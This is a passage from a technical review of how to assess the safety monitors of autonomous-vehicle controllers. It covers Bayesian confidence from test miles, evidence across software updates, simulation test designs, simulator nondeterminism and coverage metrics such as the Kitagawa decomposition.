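The formula puts all of the assessor's doubt on a car only slightly worse than a human driver, because that car is the hardest to rule out. A much worse car would probably have killed someone during the test. An assessor who starts 90 per cent confident that the car meets the target ($\theta=0.9$) needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95 per cent confidence. A car at the human rate has a 47 per cent chance of driving that far without a death, and a car that meets the target has a 99 per cent chance, so the driving cuts the assessor's doubt from 10 per cent to 5. An assessor who starts 10 per cent confident needs 476 million miles, far more than the 275 million that the standard method requires.

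Most of the saving comes from the initial 90 per cent, which needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple monitor, verified by conventional methods, could provide it. But a verified monitor may not cover every hazard, so the assessor also needs an argument that the controller rarely produces hazards outside the monitor's specification. Retraining the controller can undermine that argument. Zhao and colleagues recognise this and treat a constant failure rate as only a first approximation for a car whose learned parts keep changing.

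### Carrying evidence over to an updated car

For a major update, Zhao and colleagues add one more belief, the assessor's confidence $\varphi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven $n_A$ miles and the new one $n_B$ miles, all without a death, the lowest justifiable confidence that the new version is at least as safe as a human driver is:

$$\frac{(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\varphi)(1-p_l)^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}}$$

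The numerator represents the case where both versions meet the target. The denominator adds two bad cases. In one, both versions are slightly worse than a human driver. In the other, the old version was almost perfect, with the lowest failure rate thought possible, $p_l$, and the update made the car slightly worse than a human driver.

The table assumes that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and that $\theta$ is 0.9. Zhao and colleagues give the extra miles, and the middle column follows from their formula.

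| Confidence that the update did no harm | Confidence in the new version before it drives | Extra miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 |
| 99% | 94% | about 19 million |
| 80% | 74% | about 170 million |

An assessor who is certain that the update did no harm can count the old version's miles towards the new version's record. If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident of this, the new version needs more driving than the old one did, despite the old one's clean record. Confidence in an untested new version could not exceed 78 per cent however far the old version had driven, because an excellent record is also what the assessor would expect if the old car was almost perfect and the update made it less safe.

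The number $\varphi$ has to describe the whole car, including its monitor. In simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, a controller that drove better on its own did not make the car with its monitor safer. Even if tests of the controller alone give a developer high confidence that it has improved, they are therefore not enough to justify a high $\varphi$.

### Recording false alarms and misses separately

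Logs of a monitor's decisions contain far more data than crash records, because a monitor makes many decisions on every drive. Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine how much detail such logs need in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They propose recording the software version, the driving conditions, and the monitor's input and decision each time it allows the controller's plan or intervenes. An analyst later labels each decision as correct, a false alarm or a miss.

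If the monitor allowed the plan, the analyst can usually label it from what happened next, but if the monitor intervened, the analyst has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad cite simulated replays by Terrosi and colleagues, and researchers who reconstructed what would have happened in events on public roads, including how other road users might have reacted. Such reconstructions depend on a model and can be wrong.

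As long as the monitor makes no errors, conservative Bayesian inference gives the same result whether analysts separate missed hazards from false alarms or record only whether each decision was right or wrong. After a single error, the results can differ enormously. Suppose an assessor believes that even a good monitor sometimes fails, but cannot rule out that a good one would only ever miss hazards and never raise a false alarm. If the monitor then raises one false alarm, the assessor has reason to think that it is not a good monitor. The lowest justifiable confidence drops to zero, and no number of correct decisions afterwards can restore it. If the log shows only "one error", the assessor cannot reason this way, and the seemingly cautious calculation is too optimistic because it lets confidence recover after a finite number of correct decisions.

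The assessor can avoid the collapse with evidence that a good monitor makes both kinds of error at least occasionally. Recovery may still take a very long time. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first error and then needs about ten trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as estimated from the log without labels. If the labels are permanently missing, they recommend repeating the calculation for every possible split between false alarms and misses, which means three calculations for two unlabelled errors, and using the lowest result.

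Their measure is errors per decision, not the miss rate. In an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two hazards. Its miss rate is 50 per cent if four decisions called for an intervention, but 1 per cent if 200 did. After a controller update, fewer situations may call for an intervention, so misses per decision can fall while the miss rate rises. A fully labelled log would show this because it also records the hazards that the monitor caught.

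Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant software changes, so the method does not carry evidence across an update. Their numbers are illustrations rather than fleet data. They also show that if the assessor doubts that decisions are independent, confidence first rises with the number of correct decisions and eventually falls, because a very long run without errors may only mean that conditions were easy for a long time.

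### Human supervisors

Test cars often have a safety driver, a person who watches the automated system and takes over when it fails. A better controller can also lower this person's coverage, because someone who has watched the car drive well for weeks may start to trust it and pay less attention. This reason doesn't apply to an unchanged automatic monitor, which responds to the same situation in the same way after the controller is updated.

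In an invented example, a controller produces 100 hazards over a certain distance, and the safety driver prevents 90 of them from becoming crashes. An update halves every type of hazard, so the mix stays the same. An automatic monitor with 90 per cent coverage would now prevent 45 of 50 crashes. But if the safety driver has become less attentive and prevents only 40, coverage falls to 80 per cent and the car still crashes ten times.

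The example also shows why a fall in takeovers, or disengagements, does not prove safety. The safety driver took over 90 times before the update and 40 times after it, but the number of crashes did not change. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data to forecast future disengagements, but warned against treating such figures as a measure of safety. The 2020 paper adds that drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a danger that passes without consequences. It also argues that better automation probably makes drivers less able to intervene, because they trust the car more and watch the traffic less closely, though neither paper measured this effect.

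Some evidence comes from a simulator study by Saxby and colleagues with 168 participants, described in *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle* (DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki, 2020). One group spent 30 minutes steering a simulated car along a curved road in gusting wind, while the other supervised a fully automated car. Everyone then drove manually for four minutes, knowing that an emergency would occur. The people who had been supervising crashed more often, even though steering in the wind was tiring. DiMatteo and colleagues do not give the crash rates, so the size of the difference is unclear.

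The study compares supervising with driving, but a closer parallel to a software update would be to compare supervising a good controller with supervising a poor one. The emergency also came after the participants had taken over, so the study measured how well they drove after supervising, not whether they would have noticed the automation failing.

Fatigue may not be the only cause. DiMatteo and colleagues also cite research by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, who found that driving performance got worse after only a few minutes of supervision, too soon for anyone to be tired. One theory is that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands less of it. If so, regular breaks would not fully solve the problem. In aviation, US accident investigators found that inadequate attention played a major role in 31 of 37 serious airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, a period of growing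 automation. This does not show that automation made pilots less attentive, since there is no comparison with earlier decades.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, after both the controller and its human supervisor failed. According to DiMatteo and colleagues' summary of the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, the software had apparently mistaken the pedestrian for something else. The safety driver was looking down just before the impact, did not have her hands on the wheel and did not brake in time. A single crash cannot show whether she would have been more attentive in a car that made more mistakes.

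The car had no system to check whether she was paying attention. DiMatteo and colleagues argue that automated cars need one, but such a system is itself a monitor that can miss inattention and raise false alarms. If it fails to notice that a driver has fallen asleep, nobody is supervising the car. If it warns attentive drivers too often, they may learn to ignore it.

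## Test designs that separate harder hazards from a weak monitor

Crash records can show which crashes remain after a controller update, but not why the monitor missed them. In a simulator, developers can look for the cause by repeating the same hazard and changing one component at a time.

Suppose an old controller crashes 100 times in a simulated test, and the monitor prevents 80 of those crashes. A new controller crashes 50 times in the same test, and the monitor prevents 27. Coverage has fallen from 80 to 54 per cent, and misses have risen from 20 to 23. These figures are invented, and several examples below return to them. The fall could have any of these explanations:

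- The hazard mix has changed. For example, side traffic now causes a larger share of the crashes, and the monitor was always poor at detecting it.
- Within-type coverage has fallen. The monitor now misses more of the pedestrian crashes, perhaps because the new controller approaches pedestrians faster.
- Some of the remaining hazards are beyond any feasible monitor, such as a pedestrian who steps out three metres in front of a car at 50 km/h.
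- A better monitor would have prevented some of the remaining crashes.

Harder hazards and a weak monitor can both contribute to the same missed failure. If the new controller drives faster, the monitor may have to detect obstacles 40 metres away instead of 25. A monitor with a range of 30 metres then faces harder hazards and is also inadequate for them, because one with a longer range would have stopped the car.

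### Testing every controller with every monitor

The most direct design pairs each controller with each monitor. Terrosi and colleagues tested five controllers but only one monitor. Testing a second monitor would have taken less work than testing the first, because each controller has to drive without a monitor only once, and the researchers could have replayed the same crashes with the second monitor.

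Here monitor A is the one from the example, and the table gives two possible results for a monitor B:

| Coverage | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 80% | 54% |
| Monitor B, if it copes with the new hazards | 90% | 86% |
| Monitor B, if it does not | 90% | 61% |

If B's coverage stays at 86 per cent, most of the new controller's hazards are manageable and A has a weakness that engineers could fix. If B's coverage drops to 61 per cent, both monitors have lost about a third of their coverage. The hazards may be physically harder to avoid, or both monitors may miss the same kinds of hazard. For example, two LiDAR monitors that ignore thin obstacles would produce this result even if every crash were easy to avoid.

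The comparison also depends on how cautious each monitor is, since one that brakes at every reflection has high coverage with any controller. Testers can set both monitors to the same false alarm rate with the old controller, then keep those settings for the new one. If a monitor was trained on the old controller's behaviour, they should also test a version retrained on the new controller's behaviour. Better coverage after retraining would suggest that the original training data was outdated.

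### Giving monitors a fixed library of hazards

A hazard library is a set of dangerous situations that testers can repeat. If the library fixes how the car moves until the monitor brakes, the controller does not affect the test, so an unchanged monitor gets the same result before and after the controller's update. Such a library is useful for comparing monitors, or for checking that a retrained monitor still catches what it caught before.

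To study the update itself, testers can fix only the start of each situation and let both controllers drive. The crashes in the example might come from a library of 300 situations:

| Outcome without a monitor | Situations | Monitor prevents, old controller | Monitor prevents, new controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both controllers crash | 40 | 32 | 24 |
| Only the old controller crashes | 60 | 48 | – |
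| Only the new controller crashes | 10 | – | 3 |
| Neither crashes | 190 | – | – |

The new controller avoids 60 of the old one's crashes. The monitor used to prevent 80 per cent of those 60, and 80 per cent of the crashes in the 40 situations where both controllers crash, so removing the 60 would not by itself have changed its coverage. In the 40 shared situations, coverage falls to 60 per cent because the new controller crashes in a different way. Ten new crashes lower overall coverage to 54 per cent.

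The counts do not show why the 40 shared situations became harder for the monitor. The car may now arrive too fast to stop, or approach from an angle the monitor does not cover. Hazards also occur at different rates in the library than on the road, so the rise from 20 to 23 misses does not mean the car would crash more often in traffic. Estimating its crash rate there requires a statistical adjustment for this difference.

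The choice of situations can favour one controller. If testers fill the library with the old controller's crashes, the new one will probably look good, because the library leaves out situations that only the new controller handles badly. The library should therefore include crashes from both controllers, along with situations from other sources.

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, compared two ways of generating situations at a simulated junction. One method chose situations at random, while the other favoured the conditions it had used least so far. They weakened a car's emergency braking, for example by making it react to other vehicles only within 1.5 metres instead of 2.5. They expected the systematic method to reveal more failures, but the random one did. Random generation may therefore be enough for finding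 faults, but measuring within-type coverage also requires enough crashes of each type, including rare ones.

Testers also have to check that each situation happened as planned. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta) describes separate checks for whether a run matched the intended scenario and whether the car met its safety requirement. Suppose a test calls for another car to cut in, but the tested car brakes early and the other car never cuts in. The tested car has avoided a crash, but the run gives no evidence of how it handles cut-ins.

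Simulated objects can also fail to stay in place. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, considered 23 roadside objects for one group of CARLA scenarios. Seven passed every check made before the simulator applied physics, but then tipped over, rolled away or sank into the road.

### Matching distance, route and speed

If drives end at the first crash, better controllers get further along the route. Testers can avoid this by dividing the route into short stretches and starting every controller at the beginning of each stretch, even if it crashed on the previous one.

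The earlier invented example of a two-kilometre route shows the difference. The monitor was weak on the second kilometre, and coverage was 85 per cent with the weaker controller but 76 per cent with the better one. If each controller starts 1,000 times on each kilometre, the results are:

| | Weaker controller | Better controller |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes on the first kilometre (missed) | 900 (90) | 600 (60) |
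| Crashes on the second kilometre (missed) | 900 (540) | 600 (360) |
| Coverage | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Vehicle crashes per km | 0.315 | 0.21 |

Bench2Drive, a public set of CARLA tests, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with a single critical event, such as a pedestrian emerging from between parked cars (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*).

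Speed is harder to match because the controller chooses it. Testers can make both controllers enter each stretch at 40 km/h, but this hides part of the update's effect if the new controller would normally enter at 50. Two controllers may also need different speeds to complete the same maneuver. In one test by Bulat and colleagues, cars had to turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic. Some gaps were long enough only for a car that was already moving. Two learned controllers took every such gap, while a rule-based one took none because it always started from a standstill.

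It is therefore best to run both versions of the test. Drives with a fixed entry speed compare the controllers under equal conditions, and drives in which each controller chooses its own speed include the effect of that choice. Matched stretches also cannot replace complete trips, because on a real road a better controller reaches the difficult second kilometre more often.

### Varying difficulty in graded steps

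Hazard types such as "crossing pedestrian" contain both easy and difficult cases. Testers can separate them by changing one measured quantity in steps and holding the rest of the scene constant.

Bulat and colleagues did this for controllers without a monitor. In one test, two parked cars left a corridor between them, which the researchers narrowed in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. They classed the corridor as blocked below 2.30 metres, which is the width of the car plus room for mirrors and clearance. For each width they estimated the probability that the controller would attempt the passage, which they call commitment, and the probability that it would get through without contact, which they call competence. Where the results were mixed, they fitted a curve of this form to each:

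$$P(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-x^*)}}$$

Here $x$ is the width, $\beta$ determines how steeply the probability rises, and $x^*$ is the boundary, the width at which the probability is one half.

The learned controller TFv6 had its commitment boundary at 2.82 metres and its competence boundary at 2.84 metres, so it stopped attempting corridors at about the width where it could no longer pass. BridgeDrive, also a learned controller, could pass cleanly from 2.90 metres but attempted every width, including the closed corridor. It pushed one of the parked cars up to 55 metres. The two controllers needed similar widths to pass, but only BridgeDrive would give a monitor many hazards in narrow corridors.

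The same method could measure a monitor's coverage. Testers could have a pedestrian step out at distances from 40 metres down to 10 and plot coverage against distance for each controller. If the curves match but the new controller crashes mostly at short distances, the change in hazard mix explains the fall in overall coverage. If the new controller's curve is lower at the same distance, within-type coverage has fallen, perhaps because the car approaches differently.

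The steps in difficulty must follow a physical quantity, because a hazard that is hard for the controller may be easy for the monitor. For example, no controller can get through a fully blocked road, but a monitor only needs to stop the car in front of it.

No single quantity covers all the difficulty. Bulat and colleagues placed 14 different objects in the same position at the edge of the lane. TFv6 drove past 12 of them in every run but would not drive past the other two, a vending machine and a plastic chair, in two of three runs each. Results can also be too irregular to give a clear boundary. For one of the left-turn tests, the interval for TFv6's competence boundary ran from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds, most of the range they tested.

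Difficulties can also interact. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi tested a fast turn in reverse under 1,152 combinations of weather, timing and other settings. The controller had succeeded 90 per cent of the time under its development conditions, but the researchers accepted only 17 per cent of the new trials. They point out that testers can vary quantities one at a time only if each affects the result independently. If rain matters mainly at high speed, for example, the tests must combine the two. Their grid also included settings that should make no difference, such as day or night for a controller that does not use a camera. A change in the results there would have revealed a fault in the test.

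### Repeating training from several random starts

The results of all these tests apply to particular controllers. To find out whether a training method usually lowers coverage, researchers have to repeat the training from different random starting values and measure the change in coverage each time.

With $R$ training runs, the standard error of the average change is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_D^2}{R}}$$

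Here $\sigma_T$ is the variation in the true change between training runs, and $\sigma_D$ is the measurement error from testing each controller on a limited number of drives. More drives reduce only $\sigma_D$. If $\sigma_T$ is 8 percentage points, five training runs leave a standard error of at least 3.6 points, however many drives the researchers add.

If rises and falls were equally likely, six independent runs would all go in the same direction about 3 per cent of the time, so six falls out of six would be fairly good evidence of a tendency.

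The researchers also need to decide in advance which checkpoints to compare, for example those saved after one million and two million training steps. If they pick the best controller from each run afterwards, they may pick ones that did well in the test by chance.

Versions of one controller can behave differently even when their overall scores are similar. Bulat and colleagues tested three checkpoints of a controller called PlanT 2.0, with average driving scores between 70.4 and 72.6. One stopped in three of its 12 runs at blocked corridors, while the other two never stopped. Bulat and colleagues do not say whether the checkpoints came from separate training runs, so the difference may not be due to random starting values.

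Testing across repeated training runs also cannot replace testing the controller the developer plans to release. Even if coverage falls in only one run out of ten, the developer may have picked the controller from that run.

### A reference monitor with perfect knowledge

A reference monitor exists only in the simulator, where it reads the exact position and speed of everything around the car from the simulator's data. It uses the same brakes as the tested monitor. Testers replay each crash with both monitors. If the reference monitor also fails to prevent a crash, braking could not have prevented it. The number of crashes that only the reference monitor prevents measures the tested monitor's shortfall.

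The test needs a rule for when the reference monitor may start to brake. Almost any crash is avoidable if the car stops a minute earlier, so testers might let the monitor brake only once the current positions and speeds put the car on course for a collision. The monitor receives the position of a child standing at the kerb, but no advance information that the child will run into the road two seconds later.

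Physics then sets the limit. A car at speed $v$ on a road with friction coefficient $\mu$ needs at least this distance to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity:

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Chandra Shekar and colleagues used friction coefficients of 0.9 for clear weather and 0.6 for rain. At 50 km/h these give stopping distances of about 11 and 16 metres, not counting any delay in the brakes. If a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead and stays in the lane, the reference monitor can stop the car in time in clear weather but not in rain.

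For the two controllers in the example, the results might be:

| | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors prevent the crash | 80 | 27 |
| Only the reference monitor prevents it | 15 | 13 |
| Neither prevents it | 5 | 10 |
| Controller crashes | 100 | 50 |

Coverage is the share of crashes that were avoidable by braking, multiplied by the share of those that the tested monitor prevented:

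$$\frac{95}{100}\times\frac{80}{95}=0.80\qquad\qquad \frac{40}{50}\times\frac{27}{40}=0.54$$

The share of crashes that were avoidable fell from 95 to 80 per cent. That alone would have cut coverage to 67 per cent. The rest of the drop occurred because the monitor prevented a smaller share of the avoidable crashes, 68 per cent with the new controller compared with 84 per cent with the old one. The new controller's hazards were therefore harder, and the monitor was also inadequate for many of them. The avoidable crashes may also have become harder to prevent, for instance by leaving less time to brake, and graded tests could show whether they did.

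"Unavoidable" here means that braking cannot prevent the crash. Chandra Shekar and colleagues note that a rapid turn may still avoid an impact when the car is too close to brake in time. Such a crash counts as preventable only if the monitor should be able to steer.

No real monitor has perfect knowledge, so engineers cannot expect to remove the whole shortfall. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a LiDAR detector that is certain to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if:

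$$y\ge kx+b$$

The constants $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of $k=0.02$ and $b=0.1$ metres, the detector is certain to pick up an obstacle half a metre tall only if it is within 20 metres. On a dry road, a car at 70 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop. The reference monitor would prevent the collision, but this detector might not. A second reference monitor with the same sensor limits as the detector would show how much of the shortfall comes from the sensor and how much from the rest of the design.

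Testers should also be wary of using an expert driving program as the reference. Bulat and colleagues tested a rule-based expert that receives exact information from the simulator. In one scenario, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left at least 2.32 metres, enough for the car to pass. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs. If the researchers had used the expert to decide which situations were passable, they would have wrongly labelled all 36 runs as blocked. A braking reference is simpler, but testers should still check its results, for example by replaying a sample of crashes with full braking from several moments.

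A model of a careful human driver is suitable for deciding what society can reasonably expect of a car, but it would hide some of the monitor's weaknesses. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses such a model to judge which sudden cut-ins a car should be able to avoid. Waymo has compared its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the conflict. A careful driver still needs time to react. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h on a dry road, a driver with a one-second reaction time needs about 25 metres to stop, while the reference monitor needs 11. Under the human model, this crash would count as unpreventable, but it would still add to the monitor's shortfall because the reference monitor could have prevented it.

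### When paired replay can be trusted

Paired replay isolates one crash sequence, but a fixed braking window, such as the two seconds that Terrosi and colleagues used, does not suit every speed and road. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car has to start braking at least this long before it would have hit it:

$$t=\frac{v}{2\mu g}$$

At 50 km/h on a dry road, the car must start braking at least 0.8 seconds before the predicted impact to avoid a crash, so a two-second window leaves some time for detection. At 100 km/h in rain, it must start braking at least 2.4 seconds before. With a two-second window, the monitor would miss every crash of this kind, and a timely alert 2.5 seconds ahead would count as a false alarm.

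Testers can calculate a separate window for each crash from the car's speed, the road surface and the obstacle's movement. They can also record which object triggered each alert, so that an early alert about a van the car later hits counts as a warning and one about a harmless tree counts as a false alarm. Testers should also run some drives with the monitor active throughout, to include any crashes it causes.

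The method also requires the original crash to happen again when nothing has changed. If it fails to recur by chance, the monitor gets credit for preventing it. Suppose a share $q$ of crashes disappears in this way, independently of the monitor, and true coverage is $c$. The test then shows:

$$\text{apparent coverage}=q+(1-q)c$$

If 20 per cent of the new controller's crashes fail to recur, its true coverage of 54 per cent looks like 63 per cent. If crashes fail to recur more often with one controller than with the other, that alone can create or hide a difference in measured coverage.

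CARLA does not always reproduce a run exactly. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, ran each of six short scenarios 1,000 times in CARLA 0.9.6. Positions differed from the average path by up to 59 centimetres. Before any collision, the deviations stayed below one centimetre as long as the load on the computer was at or below 75 per cent. Even a car that was not involved in a collision began to deviate about five seconds after it. Rare deviations are easy to overlook. In an early test, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, but three deviated by around ten centimetres or more.

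Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same random seed. The runs matched exactly until a collision, then split into two outcomes with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The match before the collision is encouraging for replay, which only has to reproduce the drive up to the crash.

Osikowicz and colleagues found much more variation. With a learned controller in CARLA 0.9.15, runs differed considerably within the first ten seconds, and 43.6 per cent of the Bench2Drive scenarios gave different test results when repeated. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results most affected. In the simpler MetaDrive simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios changed, but the researchers had to use a different controller. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) also found that inconsistent results were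 common, using two simulators and five test set-ups.

These studies used different software versions and traffic, so none of them gives the error rate for the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, which used the older CARLA 0.8.4. Terrosi and colleagues replayed the controller's recorded actions, so a slightly different camera image could not change what the controller did, but the recorded actions also could not correct a small drift in the car's position. Chance and colleagues found runs of 10 to 20 seconds sufficient, whereas a drive of 3.4 kilometres at no more than 50 km/h takes at least four minutes.

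Testers can replay every crash several times with the monitor switched off, set aside those that don't recur reliably, and report how many they excluded for each controller. They shouldn't ignore the excluded crashes, because near misses and glancing blows are probably the least repeatable and may be more common with the better controller.

### Deciding which controller is better

Testers need to define improvement before they can test whether coverage falls as the controller improves. Many CARLA tests use a driving score, which multiplies the share of the route the car completes by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. A controller can sometimes raise this score by hitting an obstacle and pushing past it, because the extra distance outweighs the collision penalty.

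Bulat and colleagues therefore also calculated decision accuracy, which is the average of how often the controller passes cleanly when it can and how often it stops when it should. The scores in the table are averages over the parked-car test and two left-turn tests.

| Controller | Driving score | Decision accuracy | Stops at blocked corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 | 12 of 12 |
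| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 | 0 of 12 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 | 0 of 12 |
| TF++ | 59.5 | 0.49 | 12 of 12 |

BridgeDrive has a clearly better driving score than TF++, but it hits the parked cars whenever they block the road. If a monitor's coverage fell after BridgeDrive replaced TF++, that would not be an example of coverage falling with a safer controller. Chandra Shekar and colleagues had a similar problem in their stunt tests, where a looser score based on the car's final direction ranked the worst setting best.

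Bulat and colleagues retrained a warehouse robot's whole navigation network and compared it with the original on gaps between stacks of cartons that were not part of the new training. The original got through only 11 of 35 passable gaps cleanly, but it stopped in all 15 trials with a blocked gap and touched a stack once in all 50 trials. The retrained network got through all 35 passable gaps cleanly but hit the stacks in all 15 blocked trials. The researchers did not test a monitor, so it is unclear how many of these collisions one would have prevented.

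A study of safety monitors should measure controller improvement mainly by crash rate, ideally with severe crashes listed separately. It should report progress along the route as a separate result, because a controller that never moves would look perfect on crash rate alone.

### A test plan for one controller update

A developer with an old controller, a new controller and one existing monitor could proceed as follows:

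1. Before testing, define an improvement as a lower controller crash rate, and choose the hazard types, the false alarm limit and the largest acceptable vehicle crash rate.
2. Run both controllers without the monitor on the same short stretches, once at their own speeds and once at a fixed entry speed. Restart after every crash so that both cover the same road.
3. Replay each crash several times with the monitor off. Set aside those that don't recur reliably, and count them separately for each controller.
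4. Replay the remaining crashes with the existing monitor, a second monitor of a different design and the reference monitor. Calculate the braking window separately for each crash.
5. Sort the crashes by hazard type and by whether one or both controllers crashed in that situation. With 100 crashes of one type and coverage near 60 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 10 percentage points either way, so rare types need extra runs.
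6. For any type in which coverage fell, vary distance, speed or visibility in graded steps, and combine those that are likely to interact.
7. Drive complete trips with the monitor active throughout, including traffic behind the car, to measure the vehicle crash rate and any crashes that the monitor causes.
8. If the vehicle crash rate is too high, use the results of the replays to choose a remedy. Where only the reference monitor prevents the crashes, improve the monitor or its sensors. Where even the reference monitor fails, change the controller so that it avoids the hazard earlier, or add a response other than braking. Then repeat the tests with the changed car.

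## Data analysis that separates hazard mix from monitor performance

The tests in such a plan produce counts of prevented crashes, missed crashes and false alarms. Analysts then have to work out why the counts differ between the old and new controllers. Some popular scores get worse just because a better controller crashes less often, so analysts need to choose their scores carefully.

### Scores that fall when crashes become rarer

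At a workshop in February 2021, Terrosi and colleagues presented preliminary results from their CARLA project. Between the first controller and the fifth, the monitor's recall, which here means the same as coverage, hardly changed. Two other scores collapsed:

| Score | C1 | C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| False-positive rate | 0.0029 | 0.0058 |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.68 | 0.28 |

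The slides conclude that the monitor gets closer to random guessing as the controller gets more training. That conclusion doesn't follow, because of what the authors counted. Each crash is a true positive (TP) if the monitor prevented it and a false negative (FN) if not. Each safe time step is a false positive (FP) if it has an alert and a true negative (TN) if not. Precision and the Matthews correlation combine these counts as follows:

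$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$\text{Matthews correlation}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation is 1 for a perfect monitor and about 0 for one that guesses. Like precision, it mixes two units. A prevented crash counts as one success, however long the danger lasted, but false positives are counted per time step, so a three-second false alarm at ten steps per second counts as 30.

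If $R$ is recall, $F$ the false-positive rate and $k$ the number of safe time steps per crash, then:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{R}{R+Fk}$$

A controller that drives longer between crashes has a larger $k$, which lowers precision even if $R$ and $F$ stay the same. The figures in the slides imply about 150 safe steps per crash for C1 and 1,150 for C5. The monitor had 0.75 successes and 0.44 false positives per crash for C1, compared with 0.74 successes and 6.7 false positives for C5. If the false-positive rate had stayed at C1's level, precision would still have fallen to 0.18. It fell further, to 0.10, because that rate doubled.

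The Matthews correlation fell for the same reason. When safe time steps vastly outnumber everything else, it is roughly the square root of precision times recall, which gives 0.69 for C1 and 0.27 for C5. Random guessing would give very different results, because a monitor that raised alerts at random in 0.58 per cent of time steps would have raised one in only about 11 per cent of the two-second windows before a crash.

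Precision also depends on the simulator's step rate. At 20 steps per second instead of 10, the same false alarms would fill twice as many steps, and C1's precision would fall from 0.63 to 0.46.

The slides' figures for C2 are inconsistent, which undermines what would otherwise seem a cleaner comparison with C1. The slides list the same false-positive rate for both, while precision falls from 0.63 for C1 to 0.14 for C2. With that false-positive rate and a precision of 0.14, C2's accuracy (the share of all counts that are correct) would be 0.997, but the slides give 0.992.

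This effect is well known in medicine. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that as a disease becomes rarer, a positive result is less likely to mean that the patient has it. Precision is still worth reporting because it shows how often an alert is justified, but it can't show whether a monitor has become worse at catching crashes.

Terrosi and colleagues (2022) instead reported coverage and the false alarm rate. Coverage has only crashes in its denominator, so longer safe driving does not explain its drop to 0.57 with C5 at default traffic.

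### Standardisation and the Kitagawa decomposition

Coverage can still fall because the hazard mix has changed. Standardisation removes this effect by applying one fixed mix to both controllers. Demographers do the same when they compare death rates in countries with different age structures. If $s_i$ is the share of hazard type $i$ in the chosen standard mix and $c_i$ is the monitor's within-type coverage, then:

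$$\text{standardised coverage}=\sum_i s_i\,c_i$$

The shares must be of controller crashes, not of situations on the road, or the result will contain the covariance error that Popov and Strigini warn about.

This example compares the old controller from the earlier three-hazard example with a new one for which coverage within hazard types also falls. All the numbers are invented.

| Hazard type | Old crashes | Old coverage | New crashes | New coverage |
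|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 70 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Side traffic | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Total | 100 | 0.77 | 32 | 0.50 |

Weighted by the old mix, the new controller's coverage is $0.7\times0.8+0.2\times0.5+0.1\times0.2=0.68$, so the monitor has lost 9 percentage points that are not due to the change in mix. Weighted by the new mix, coverage falls from 0.57 to 0.50, a loss of 7 points. Both results are correct. They differ because the loss in within-type coverage matters more when obstacles ahead are common.

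The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to avoid choosing between them in 1955. Her decomposition uses the average of the old and new values as weights. If $w_i$ is the share of type $i$ among a controller's crashes, the change in coverage is:

$$\underbrace{\sum_i\left(w_i^{\text{new}}-w_i^{\text{old}}\right)\frac{c_i^{\text{old}}+c_i^{\text{new}}}{2}}_{\text{change in hazard mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_i\left(c_i^{\text{new}}-c_i^{\text{old}}\right)\frac{w_i^{\text{old}}+w_i^{\text{new}}}{2}}_{\text{change in within-type coverage}}$$

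For the example, this gives:

$$\text{mix}=-0.3875\times0.85+0.175\times0.55+0.2125\times0.2\approx-0.19$$

$$\text{within-type}=-0.1\times0.506-0.1\times0.288+0\approx-0.08$$

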